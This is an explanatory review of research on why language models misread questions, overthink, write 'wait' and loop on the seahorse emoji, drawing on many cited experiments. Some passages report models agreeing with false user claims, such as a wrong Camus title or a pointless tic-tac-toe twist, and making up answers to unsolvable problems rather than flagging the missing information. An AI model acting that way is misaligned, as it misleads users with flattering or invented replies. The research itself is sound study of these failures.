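The question in the second row is the most surprising of the three, but the listener still has no reason to prefer the unusual reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reading belongs in this row. Gemini interpreted the question as being about whether mammoths, as a species, ever lived through a December. The answer to that is as obvious as the answer about last December, so hardly anyone would ask it either. Bayes' rule therefore can't justify Gemini's reading.

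Users could have a reason to ask under other readings of the question. Someone might have heard a rumour that scientists had brought the species back, but the right answer would presumably still be no, so the fourth step of the argument would fail. Someone reading about ancient Egypt might have meant December of a year when the last mammoths were still alive, and left out the year. Then "yes" would be right, but probably few users mean this.

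The calculation also leaves out people who are testing the chatbot. Suppose that testers account for another 5% at the start, taken from the plain reading, and are as likely to ask as people with the unusual reading in mind. The probabilities are then 42% for the unusual reading, 42% for testers and 15% for sincere questions about last December. If the testers also mean last December, the plain meaning has a total probability of about 58%, and "no" is again the better answer. A commenter on *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* argues that models have good reason to suspect a trick in such a question, so a clever one-word reply is exactly right. The post's author agrees that a reply such as "Year?" would be best. Suspecting a trick is therefore a better reason to ask which year the user means than to answer "yes".

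### How people respond to obvious remarks

People search for hidden meaning in remarks that seem too obvious to make. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (Liu and Demberg, 2026) analyses an earlier experiment with 24 short stories. In one story, Mary, a journalist, often goes to restaurants. A friend sees her leaving one and tells someone else, "She ate there!" Participants then estimated how often Mary usually eats when she goes to a restaurant, and explained their estimate.

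The analysis excludes unclear responses, leaving 1,056 from 193 people. In 50% of them, the participant inferred that eating was unusual for Mary, who perhaps often just has a drink. In 43.3%, the participant did not infer this, and in 6.7% they considered it but rejected it. The share of responses with this inference ranged from about 15% to 71% across stories.

People who scored higher on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test based on patterns of shapes, drew the inference more often. Liu and Demberg built a computer simulation of how this might happen. The simulated reader starts with the literal meaning, finds it pointless, and tries other interpretations until one makes sense of the remark or time runs out. More persistent readers therefore find hidden meanings more often. In this case, reading more into a plain remark is associated with better reasoning. It is also often sensible, since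 friends don't normally mention that someone ate at a restaurant.

This supports the first three steps of the surprise explanation, but only by analogy. The experiment used statements instead of questions, and participants changed their beliefs about Mary rather than deciding that "ate" had a special meaning. A listener who reacted the same way to the mammoth question would decide that the person asking has strange beliefs about mammoths, but would still answer no.

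Suspicion of a trick seems rarer. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, people seldom looked for one in the altered riddles, although some were strange questions to ask.

People can still read too much into a question. One commenter on the Obama post, who stressed being human, took "December" in the title to mean December 2016, when Obama still had all his powers but his successor had already been elected. The commenter expected an argument that such a president isn't really "serving". Another pointed out that people assume a much older year for some dates, as when someone asks who attacked America on September 11th. There is a strong assumption that a date without a year means the most recent one, but a famous event can override it for people too.

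### Whether models react to pointless remarks

Surprise can explain the models' answers only if models detect when a remark or question is pointless, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024), in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, gave several models that are now old stories in which, for example, someone reports that Mary ate at the restaurant. Half of the human responses included the inference that eating there was unusual for Mary, but the models didn't systematically draw it. The researchers attribute this to a failure to react when a remark breaks the maxim of quantity.

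Liu, Oh and Demberg tested whether newer models predict something unusual when the context calls for it. In one set of passages, Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork, and an earlier sentence describes her as either boring or surprising. In previous experiments, people who had read that Mary was surprising tended to process "fork" more easily than "shovel" by the end of the sentence. In nine open models from the Llama and Qwen families, calling Mary surprising raised the probability of "fork", but "shovel" remained more probable on average. The models predicted the next word without any reasoning.

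The researchers then had GPT-5 and two Qwen models reason about how well the last word fitted and rate it from 0 to 100. With an explicit cue such as "surprising", the models now rated the fork above the shovel, as people's reading times would suggest. None of the reasoning models preferred the unusual ending in another set of passages, where the only reason to expect news was that one person had bothered to text another.

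The mammoth question offers only this second kind of cue. None of its words signal that something is strange, so the listener has to infer this from the fact that someone asked. The experiment used statements and ratings, so it doesn't rule out surprise as a cause of wrong answers to questions, but it makes surprise a less likely cause, especially for GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning.

Language models can guess why someone is asking a question when prompted to do so. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) asked 35 people to name three plausible goals that a questioner might have, and compared their answers with goals generated by language models. The models mentioned social goals, such as getting something for a friend, less often than people did, and specific preferences, such as a dietary restriction, more often. These results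 don't show that models guess at a questioner's goals unprompted before they answer.

### The same question about other animals

A 2025 forum investigation considered almost exactly the surprise explanation. Its author wondered whether ChatGPT was charitably assuming that the user already knew about last December and must be asking something else. To check, the author asked about other extinct animals. ChatGPT, which identified itself as GPT-4, answered "no" for Japanese otters, Steller's sea cows, elephant birds, steppe bison, Neanderthals and several animals that died out many millions of years ago. The results were the same when the author asked about March instead of December.

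These answers count against the surprise explanation. Asking whether brachiosaurs were alive in December is even stranger than asking about mammoths. If the chance of someone sincerely asking the question fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 and nothing else changed, the probability of the unusual reading would rise from 72% to 96%. The model should then answer "yes" more readily for brachiosaurs than for mammoths, but it did so less readily.

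A defender could reply that brachiosaurs have no unusual reading worth asking about, whereas mammoths do because a small population survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. But the model also said "no" for *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that may have died out at nearly the same time as those mammoths. To explain that difference, the defender has to add that the mammoths' survival is much better known, which makes fame most of the explanation.

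The comparison has weaknesses. The author describes the questions about other animals as asking whether they were alive "last December". If the word "last" was in those questions, it alone would explain the "no". The author also relied on ChatGPT's own statement about which version it was, and such statements are often unreliable. In a cleaner test from the same investigation, the author changed only one word, asking about *mainland* mammoths, and the answer switched from "yes" to "no".

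The Obama post contains stronger evidence against surprise, because some of its questions are not obvious. When asked to give, in one word, the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, GPT-4.1 answered "Enslaved", as if the question were about the nineteenth century. In full-sentence answers, it usually placed June in the era of segregation instead. Someone could easily want to know about conditions last June, so surprise at an obvious question can't explain these answers.

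Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about the mammoths is more ambiguous. The visible summary mentions considering potential tricks, which fits suspicion. But it never mentions last December, so it doesn't show the model noticing that the answer for that month is obviously no and then looking for another meaning. When the user challenged the answer, Gemini defended its interpretation as the most direct and logical one. A single summary is limited evidence of how the model reached its answer, but Gemini seems more likely to have missed the ordinary reading than to have found it too easy.

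### Rival explanations

In *Links For October 2025*, Alexander suggested that models lack the assumption that "December" means last December. If the surprise explanation is right, models have that assumption but override it. The Alabama answer favours Alexander's suggestion, since the model failed to choose a recent June even when it had no reason to avoid one.

A model might lack the assumption because its training text rarely makes clear when it was written. A person who reads "in June" in a new forum post knows which June the writer means, while a model may see the same words with no date attached. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested which tense models prefer in sentences such as "The party was fun in" or "The party is fun in", followed by a year, and in prompts about real events from 2010 to 2028. In the event prompts, models favoured the past tense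 even for events still in the future, and further training to follow instructions strengthened the preference. A model with such a weak sense of the present could easily treat "were any mammoths still alive" as a question about history in general. However, older models were also trained on undated text, and the Obama post reports that GPT-4o gave the human answer more often than the later GPT-4.1.

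The forum investigation proposes three other causes. One is a tendency to agree with the user. For example, ChatGPT accepted that a story by Albert Camus is often translated as "The Strangest", although the English title is *The Stranger*. In *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025), the economist Gary Smith describes chatbots going along with a pointless idea in a similar way. He asked four of them about playing tic-tac-toe on a grid turned by 90 degrees, which changes nothing. Gemini said that experienced players might need time to overcome ingrained habits. In a later exchange, reproduced in *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a model called the idea intriguing and asked what the twist was.

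A person who was half listening might do the same, assuming that nobody would announce a new game without a new rule. So either agreement with the user or surprise at the question could explain the tic-tac-toe answers. Agreement explains the mammoth answer less well, because a model that tends to agree with the user should also have said "yes" about sea cows and brachiosaurs.

Another possible cause is that a model justifies an opening it has already written. The author asked ChatGPT whether two statements were both false: that the Earth revolves around the Sun, and that chameleons are mammals. It first answered that both were false, then defended this by objecting that the Earth *orbits* the Sun. The same process could explain the longer replies about mammoths, one of which began with "Yes" and then explained that December "was part of their natural environment". It can't explain the one-word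 reply, because the model had written nothing before the "Yes" that it could be justifying.

The investigation's preferred explanation is the influence of well-known facts. Most mammoths died out around 10,000 years ago, but some survived much longer on islands such as Wrangel, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC finds mammoth problem with extinction timeline* (2022). The discovery led to many news articles about mammoths still being alive later than scientists had thought. A question containing "mammoths" and "still alive" closely matches that news, except for the word "mainland".

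The author showed a similar effect with Roman gods. When asked whom an ancient Roman would turn to for help with fertility and motherhood, ChatGPT chose Ceres. If the user first talked about working on missions to the planet Venus, it chose Venus every time. Irrelevant context can evidently shift an answer by making one name more prominent. But the author settled on the Wrangel Island explanation after seeing which animals produced a "yes", so those results aren't an independent test of it.

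Familiar sentence patterns may also contribute. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports on MIT research which found that models can link a grammatical pattern with a topic and answer from the pattern. After learning from questions like "Where is Paris located?", a model might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Similarly, a commenter on the Obama post suggests that a question that names Germany and 7 December and requires a one-word answer resembles a history test, where the answer would probably be Hitler. This explanation fits the Germany and Alabama questions well, but the mammoth question less well, since few exams ask about mammoths in December.

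No single cause fits all the examples. The lack of a default December explains the widest range of them, and fame helps explain why mammoths differ from other animals. Surprise is hard to reconcile with the Alabama answer or the brachiosaurs.

### Results from newer models and other settings

The Obama post found that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was even less likely than GPT-4.1 to give the human answer, though it replied "Unclear" or "Year?" more often. But in the forum investigation, GPT-5 answered the mammoth question correctly in ChatGPT, where it may have reasoned for longer and may also have received extra instructions.

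Extra instructions seem to affect how often Claude fails. One commenter could not reproduce any of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website, and another received a reply that placed June in 2025. Claude did fail some of the post's tests, which were run without the website's standing instructions, which include the current date. This would be expected if the models lack a fixed present. All these tests are informal and used models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may fail much less often.

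### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A controlled experiment could use invented animals, so that no model already knows about them. Researchers would train copies of an open model on articles about, say, 40 animals that all died out in the same year. For half of the animals, several hundred articles would present the discovery of a population that outlived the rest as exciting news. For the other half, the same number of articles would give the same dates plainly. The researchers would then ask the models, for each animal, whether any were still alive in December, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with thinking on and off.

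A test would need to make the question ordinary while keeping its answer just as obvious. One version of the prompt could explain that the user has to fill in a form that asks the same thing about every species, living or extinct. If "yes" answers come from surprise at the question, they should be less common with this prompt. A control version should mention an unrelated form, in case the word "form" alone affects the answer.

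| Change to the prompt or training | Surprise at the question | Agreement with the user | Pull of famous facts | No default December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form explains why the user is asking | Fewer errors | No change | No change | No change |
| "Already extinct" replaces "still alive" | Errors remain | Errors disappear | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| The late survivors get no special attention in training | No change | No change | Fewer errors | No change |
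| The prompt gives today's date | No change | No change | No change | Fewer errors |

With "already extinct" in the question, a model that agrees with the user would answer "yes", which is now correct. A model that accepts any December in history would also answer "yes", because the animals were extinct in some Decembers. The date would then distinguish these two explanations.

To test whether models justify their openings, the researchers could ask for a one-sentence explanation before or after the one-word answer. They could also ask people the questions, giving each person only one, since anyone who had just been asked whether an extinct animal was alive in December would find the next question much less surprising.

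## Surprise during the model's own reasoning

A model can also find something unexpected in its own results, after it has read the question. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a reasoning model may spell out the word, count three, and then write "Wait" and count again, sometimes several times. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this rechecking to a mismatch between the careful count and the model's first guess, in this case two, which it forms as soon as it has read the question.

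Researchers call the first guess an internal bias because it comes from the question alone and the model may never write it down. Of the proposed links between surprise and overthinking, this one has the most experimental support.

### Measuring the first guess

To find out what the model would guess without reasoning, the researchers filled its reasoning section with a sentence about answering without further thought, closed the section, and recorded the answer that followed. They collected 64 of these direct answers to each question, using several templates, because the model's guess may be spread across several possible answers. They then let the model reason normally once.

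For questions with numerical answers, the deviation is the average distance between the direct answers $g_1, \dots, g_{64}$ and the answer $a$ that the model reached by reasoning:

$$D = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{k=1}^{64} |g_k - a|$$

For multiple-choice questions, the deviation is the share of direct answers that differ from $a$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 64 direct answers about "strawberry" are 2 and the other four are 3. If the model's reasoning leads to 3, the deviation is 60/64, or about 0.94. If the reasoning goes wrong and leads to 2, the deviation is 4/64, or about 0.06. The deviation therefore compares the direct answers with the answer the model reaches by reasoning, whether or not that answer is right.

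The researchers tested three reasoning models on counting letters, logic puzzles from the KnowLogic set, and AIME competition problems. For each model and task, they split the questions into a low-deviation half and a high-deviation half.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Tokens, low deviation | Tokens, high deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (in Chinese) | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 | 32% |
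| Letter counting (in Chinese) | QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 716 | 866 | 21% |
| Letter counting (in Chinese) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 944 | 1,229 | 30% |
| KnowLogic | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | 2,966 | 4,214 | 42% |
| KnowLogic | QwQ-32B | 29.7% | 51.6% | 5,695 | 7,167 | 26% |
| KnowLogic | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 27.2% | 5,714 | 6,928 | 21% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 7,935 | 9,764 | 23% |
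| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 73.3% | 10,240 | 13,522 | 32% |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8,882 | 12,710 | 43% |

In all nine comparisons, the model wrote more when its guess and its result were further apart, by between 21% and 43%.

Harder questions could explain this if they lead to both worse guesses and longer reasoning. To check, the researchers measured how much the model wrote before it first reached an answer. Within a task, this length was nearly the same at every level of deviation, and the extra text came after the first answer. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but a question can take no longer to answer and still leave the model less certain. On the AIME problems, deviation also depends on the size of the right answer. In one example, the model guessed about 20 and the right answer was 211. If the right answer were 900, the deviation would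 be much higher, although the guess would be equally useless.

In extreme cases, the model repeated the same text and never gave a final answer. On the letter-counting task, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did this in 6.6% of high-deviation cases and 2.8% of low-deviation ones.

### Removing the question and planting a guess

Two further experiments tested cause and effect in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its reasoning contained an answer, then let it continue. The model could still draw on its own working, but no longer on the text that had prompted the guess. They measured the saving as a share of the text that normally follows the first answer:

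$$r = \frac{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{first}}}$$

$L_{\text{with}}$ and $L_{\text{without}}$ are the average lengths with the question kept and deleted, and $L_{\text{first}}$ is the point where the first answer appears. For counting letters in English, this gives

$$r = \frac{541.0 - 453.3}{541.0 - 258.8} = \frac{87.7}{282.2} \approx 31\%$$

| Task | Saving after the first answer | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question deleted |
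|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (in English) | 31% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Letter counting (in Chinese) | 36% | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| KnowLogic | 33% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 54% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 34% | 36.7% | 46.7% |

Most of the deleted reasoning was evidently unnecessary. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gains amount to one more right answer in 2024 and three more in 2025. The researchers attribute the gains on harder tasks largely to cases where the model would otherwise have got stuck repeating itself.

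Deleting the question also removes what the model needs to check its answer properly. The overall reduction in length therefore shows that having the question available prolongs the checking, but not that a guess is responsible. Comparing cases by how far the guess was from the result gives stronger evidence. On Chinese letter counting, deleting the question shortened responses by 22% when the two were close and by 32% when they were far apart. On AIME 2024, the figures were 18% and 36%. We would expect this pattern if the question keeps bringing the model back to a guess that conflicts with the result.

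In the second experiment, the researchers changed the model's guess but kept the questions the same. They used the 500 letter-counting questions with the lowest deviation and the 500 with the highest. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement giving the answer to each question, which was false for the low-deviation questions and true for the high-deviation ones. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on statements unrelated to the test questions.

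With a false answer planted, the model's reasoning was 28% longer than the control's (455 tokens against 356), and accuracy was 83.4% instead of 89.5%. With a true answer planted, the reasoning was 31% shorter (412 tokens against 601), and accuracy was 76.6% instead of 67.0%. This is the best evidence that the model's first guess itself affects the length of its reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that has read a statement 50 times may also recall it partway through its reasoning.

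The accuracy figures show that a bad first guess can also cause wrong answers, though it usually doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% of the Chinese letter-counting questions right after reasoning, although its most common direct answer was right only 55.8% of the time. It corrected nearly all its wrong guesses on that task, but it wrote extra text to do so. Internal bias therefore mainly explains wasteful overthinking.

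### Why the guess keeps coming back

The researchers investigated how an early guess could still affect the model after hundreds of tokens of correct reasoning. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. During letter counting, the question normally received little weight. When the model was about to write "Wait" or a similar word, the weight on the question rose to more than four times its usual level. In the "strawberry" example, the weight on the letter-by-letter count fell at the same moment. They also found that the model's internal activity at the question's tokens was closely related to its direct answers, so attending to the question again could bring the guess back.

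The attention pattern fits the theory, but a useful check would also require the model to return to the question. The pattern would probably look much the same if the model were only making sure it had counted the right letter.

Dang and colleagues then tried four existing methods for shortening reasoning on the Chinese letter-counting task. The most effective, fine-tuning on short, correct solutions, roughly halved the length of responses, but high-deviation questions still produced 27% more text than low-deviation ones, compared with 31% before. With the other three methods, the difference was between 30% and 46%. The researchers conclude that these methods do not remove the effect of the guess.

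That is true of the percentages, but the effect did get smaller in tokens. The gap between the two halves was 294 tokens originally, 121 after fine-tuning, and between 210 and 258 with the other methods. A user who pays by the token would notice the improvement. But the fine-tuning method that shortened the reasoning also reduced accuracy on harder problems, from 63.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024.

### Whether the conflict counts as surprise

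The conflict is a surprise in the everyday sense if the first guess counts as an expectation. The guess resembles an expectation in some ways. The model forms it before it has the result, and the planted answers show that changing the guess changes what the model does next.

Surprisal, the measure based on probability, depends here on whether it is calculated from the question alone or from the question and the reasoning. In the invented example, 4 of 64 direct answers were "3", so given only the question, that answer has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits. After the model has gone through the word and marked three r's, "three" is almost certain to be the next word, and its surprisal is close to zero. Measuring surprisal only as the model writes would therefore miss the conflict between this result and most of the model's direct answers.

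The experiments also don't show that the model registers the mismatch. The researchers calculated the deviation themselves, from 64 answers that the model gave in separate runs. "Surprise" would be a much better name if they had found an internal signal that grew with the deviation and came just before "Wait". Without evidence of one, "a conflict between guess and result" describes the findings more accurately, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

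### Questions that cannot be answered

Sometimes the unexpected result is that a question has no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, created such questions by removing a necessary number from school mathematics problems, or by attaching the wrong question to a story, such as a question about how many pencils someone has to a story about cookies. They also used formulas with undefined variables. In the simplest example, the whole question was what the value of *a* is, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens before finally answering 2.

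The table shows results for the GSM8K word problems. The last column is the share of incomplete problems for which the model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
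| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote between two and four times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues report that the reasoning models often identified the problem early but were slow to commit to that judgement. They returned to the question repeatedly and generated guesses about what the user had meant. A model that first writes that a question may be unsolvable and later makes up an answer has gone from right to wrong, which is closer to harmful overthinking than recounting the r's in "strawberry" is.

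Training may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1 rewards answers that match a known solution, so a model rarely gets the chance to learn that "this can't be solved" is a good reply. But reasoning doesn't always cause the failure, since o1 pointed out the gap slightly more often than the models that don't reason at length. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

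Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, suggest that models defer too much to the question they receive. They told models to check first whether necessary information was missing and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B pointed out the gap 79.6% of the time with this instruction, up from 38.1%, and used 446 tokens instead of 1,249. Qwen3-32B improved from 43.0% to 81.9%. These models could evidently recognise a missing premise when told to look for one. That doesn't show that deference was why they often failed to point it out before, because the instruction also identified what might be wrong.

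The two studies also report very different results for the same model without the extra instruction. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B pointed out the gap in incomplete competition problems 5.8% of the time in Fan and colleagues' study and 67.3% of the time in Peng and colleagues' study. The rates seem to depend heavily on how the researchers ran and graded the test, so comparisons are safer within a study than between them.

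Peng and colleagues also estimated how often self-doubt, which they define as repeated checking of something already correct, contributes to overthinking. They had another language model classify R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to three sets of mathematics problems, and it labelled more than 80% of the responses to each set as overthinking. The share with self-doubt was 5.9% on the school problems and 62% on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. By this measure, self-doubt accounts for much of the excess on hard problems and very little on easy ones. Their instruction reduced the share with self-doubt to 38% on MATH-500 but raised it to 17% on the school problems, perhaps because checking the question is itself a form of doubt.

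### What "wait" marks

Words like "wait" are the most visible sign of this checking, and it is tempting to read them as expressions of surprise. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined what happens inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B just before it writes one. They broke down the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, which are recurring patterns in the numbers that the model computes. For each feature $j$, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall without it:

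$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{feature } j \text{ set to } 0)$$

They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. The first group was active mainly where the model was backtracking. The second was more varied and included features active at the end of a chain of thought or when the model started over.

To test what the features do, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked on one problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its initial approach, and another made it write repeatedly that it didn't know. A third made it reach a conclusion when strengthened and try again when weakened. The researchers also strengthened four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. All four made responses longer, by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three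 percentage points of the original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

These features affect whether the model keeps checking. For the surprise explanation to hold, at least one of them would also have to respond to a conflict between a first guess and a result, which Troitskii and colleagues did not test.

Models may also use "wait" partly as a matter of style picked up from their training data. DeepSeek's researchers had described a sudden rise in the word during reinforcement learning as an "aha moment". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B,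 improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

In most cases, models picked up the habit of writing "wait" from text written by people or other models. Of 14 models that lacked the word and then trained on written examples of reasoning, 13 adopted it. In OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage that included such examples. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to about 12. In another experiment, the researchers taught a small model to write "wait" and then trained it further with their own version of reinforcement learning. The model stopped writing the word while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so a model can get much better at solving problems without using it.

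That doesn't make the word meaningless. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it appeared in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two situations is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

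where $H$ is the rate of hits, $F$ is the rate of false alarms, and $z$ converts each rate into standard deviations. Here $d'$ is 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29, compared with 0.77 before reinforcement learning. The word became a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong.

A "wait" is less likely to follow an error when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain an error. At these rates, a "wait" would follow about 74 of those 100 passages and about 229 of the 900 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the 303 "waits" would follow an error.

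The role of "wait" also depends on where it appears in the reasoning. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to the right answer as it reasoned, and found that it often rises in one sudden jump. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces an attempt to revise the reasoning. After it, the model is mostly rechecking an answer it has already reached, as in the repeated counts of "strawberry". They also found that the probability of "Wait" as the first word of a new paragraph in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 15.4% in solutions that ended correctly and 25.8% in those that ended wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that the word causes the errors.

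### Whether changes of mind help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted a change of mind only when a model dropped one strategy for another, not every time it wrote "wait". They trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion internal numbers, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords or Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. They then had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in more than a million responses. It found them in 6.3%.

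The smallest model was right in 2.6% of the responses where it changed strategy and 16.4% of the others. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which that model almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. The results for each task are more useful.

| Task (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Responses with a change of strategy | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, change |
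|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, part of the difference arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the difference narrowed from 18 points to about 8. In crosswords, where solvers often have to give up a misleading first reading, attempts that included a change of strategy were more often correct, but this advantage was no longer statistically reliable when attempts at the same crossword problem were compared.

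Even the smaller gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing strategy causes errors. A model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly, and it might have failed anyway. The researchers interpret these changes as symptoms of instability, which fits the data better than sudden insight does.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results for larger models are less clear. For DeepSeek-R1, they report changes of strategy in 5.0% of responses in one place and in at most 0.25% in another. Both rates are low for a model known for writing "wait", so most of its "waits" probably don't lead to a new strategy. Language models may also be unreliable at finding changes of mind. Kou and colleagues tested two as judges on 60 sentences, and one judge's labels showed a fall in revisions where human experts had found a rise. However, GPT-4o's labels closely matched people's in d'Aliberti and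 Horta Ribeiro's own check.

Models did better when told to reconsider than when they changed course on their own. The researchers ran each problem a second time, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and asked for step-by-step thinking. In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gains were largest when the model had been uncertain the first time, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only half a point. Some of the benefit may come from the request to think step by step.

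### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, people discovered that asking ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji could produce a string of wrong emoji, each followed by an apology or a correction. Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers share, has no seahorse emoji. Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, points out that many people believe one exists and that a formal proposal to add it was rejected in 2018. Models may have learned the false belief from people, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have an emoji.

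Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that takes a model's internal state partway through its computation and shows which tokens it would produce at that point. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports Vogel's finding that, in the later stages, the model builds a representation that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji". This would work if the emoji existed, since a model produces a fish emoji from a similar combination of "fish" and "emoji".

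The last stage compares the internal state $h$ with a stored pattern $w_i$ for every token on the model's list. The score of each token is the dot product of the two:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

Suppose the state has only three components, with invented values of 0.9 for "sea animal", 0.6 for "horse" and 1.0 for "emoji". A fish emoji, with the pattern (1, 0, 1), scores 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. A horse emoji (0, 1, 1) scores 1.6, and the word "seahorse" (1, 1, 0) scores 1.5. A seahorse emoji (1, 1, 1) would score highest, at 2.5, but it isn't on the list, so the model produces the fish emoji.

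The model then predicts its next token from text that includes the fish. The fish doesn't match the seahorse promised earlier in the text, so a correction is a likely continuation. But the model still represents the seahorse emoji as real, so it tries again and produces another near match. Spicker reports that the cycle can end with the model abandoning the attempt or giving a wrong emoji as its final answer. Different models produce different substitutes.

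Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reproduces a slightly different explanation of the corrections. Training text often contains a statement followed by a correction, and the model continues that pattern. Both explanations could be true, since the model could have learned from such text to write "wait, no" after a visible mismatch. The logit lens supports the account of how the model reaches the wrong emoji, but it doesn't explain why the model corrects itself so many times.

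The loop occurs only when the model mistakenly believes that the emoji exists and has no token for it. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge is correct and only its means of expression fail, so that more factual training would not help. But a model that had firmly learned that the emoji doesn't exist would have no reason to attempt it, and could just say so.

The seahorse case also differs from internal bias. In letter counting, the first guess is wrong and the later result is usually right, so more checking is a waste. With the seahorse, the model correctly rejects its own output each time but continues as if a seahorse emoji existed. This can also happen in an ordinary reply, without a separate chain of thought.

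### Detecting output the model did not intend

A model can notice that the fish is wrong without remembering what it was trying to write, because any reader can see that a fish doesn't belong after the words "the seahorse emoji is". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can do more than read their own text. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a Claude model's reply, as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident.

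Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared. The model now accepted the word as intentional. The text was identical in both versions, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier internal states, which it can still access through attention. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models.

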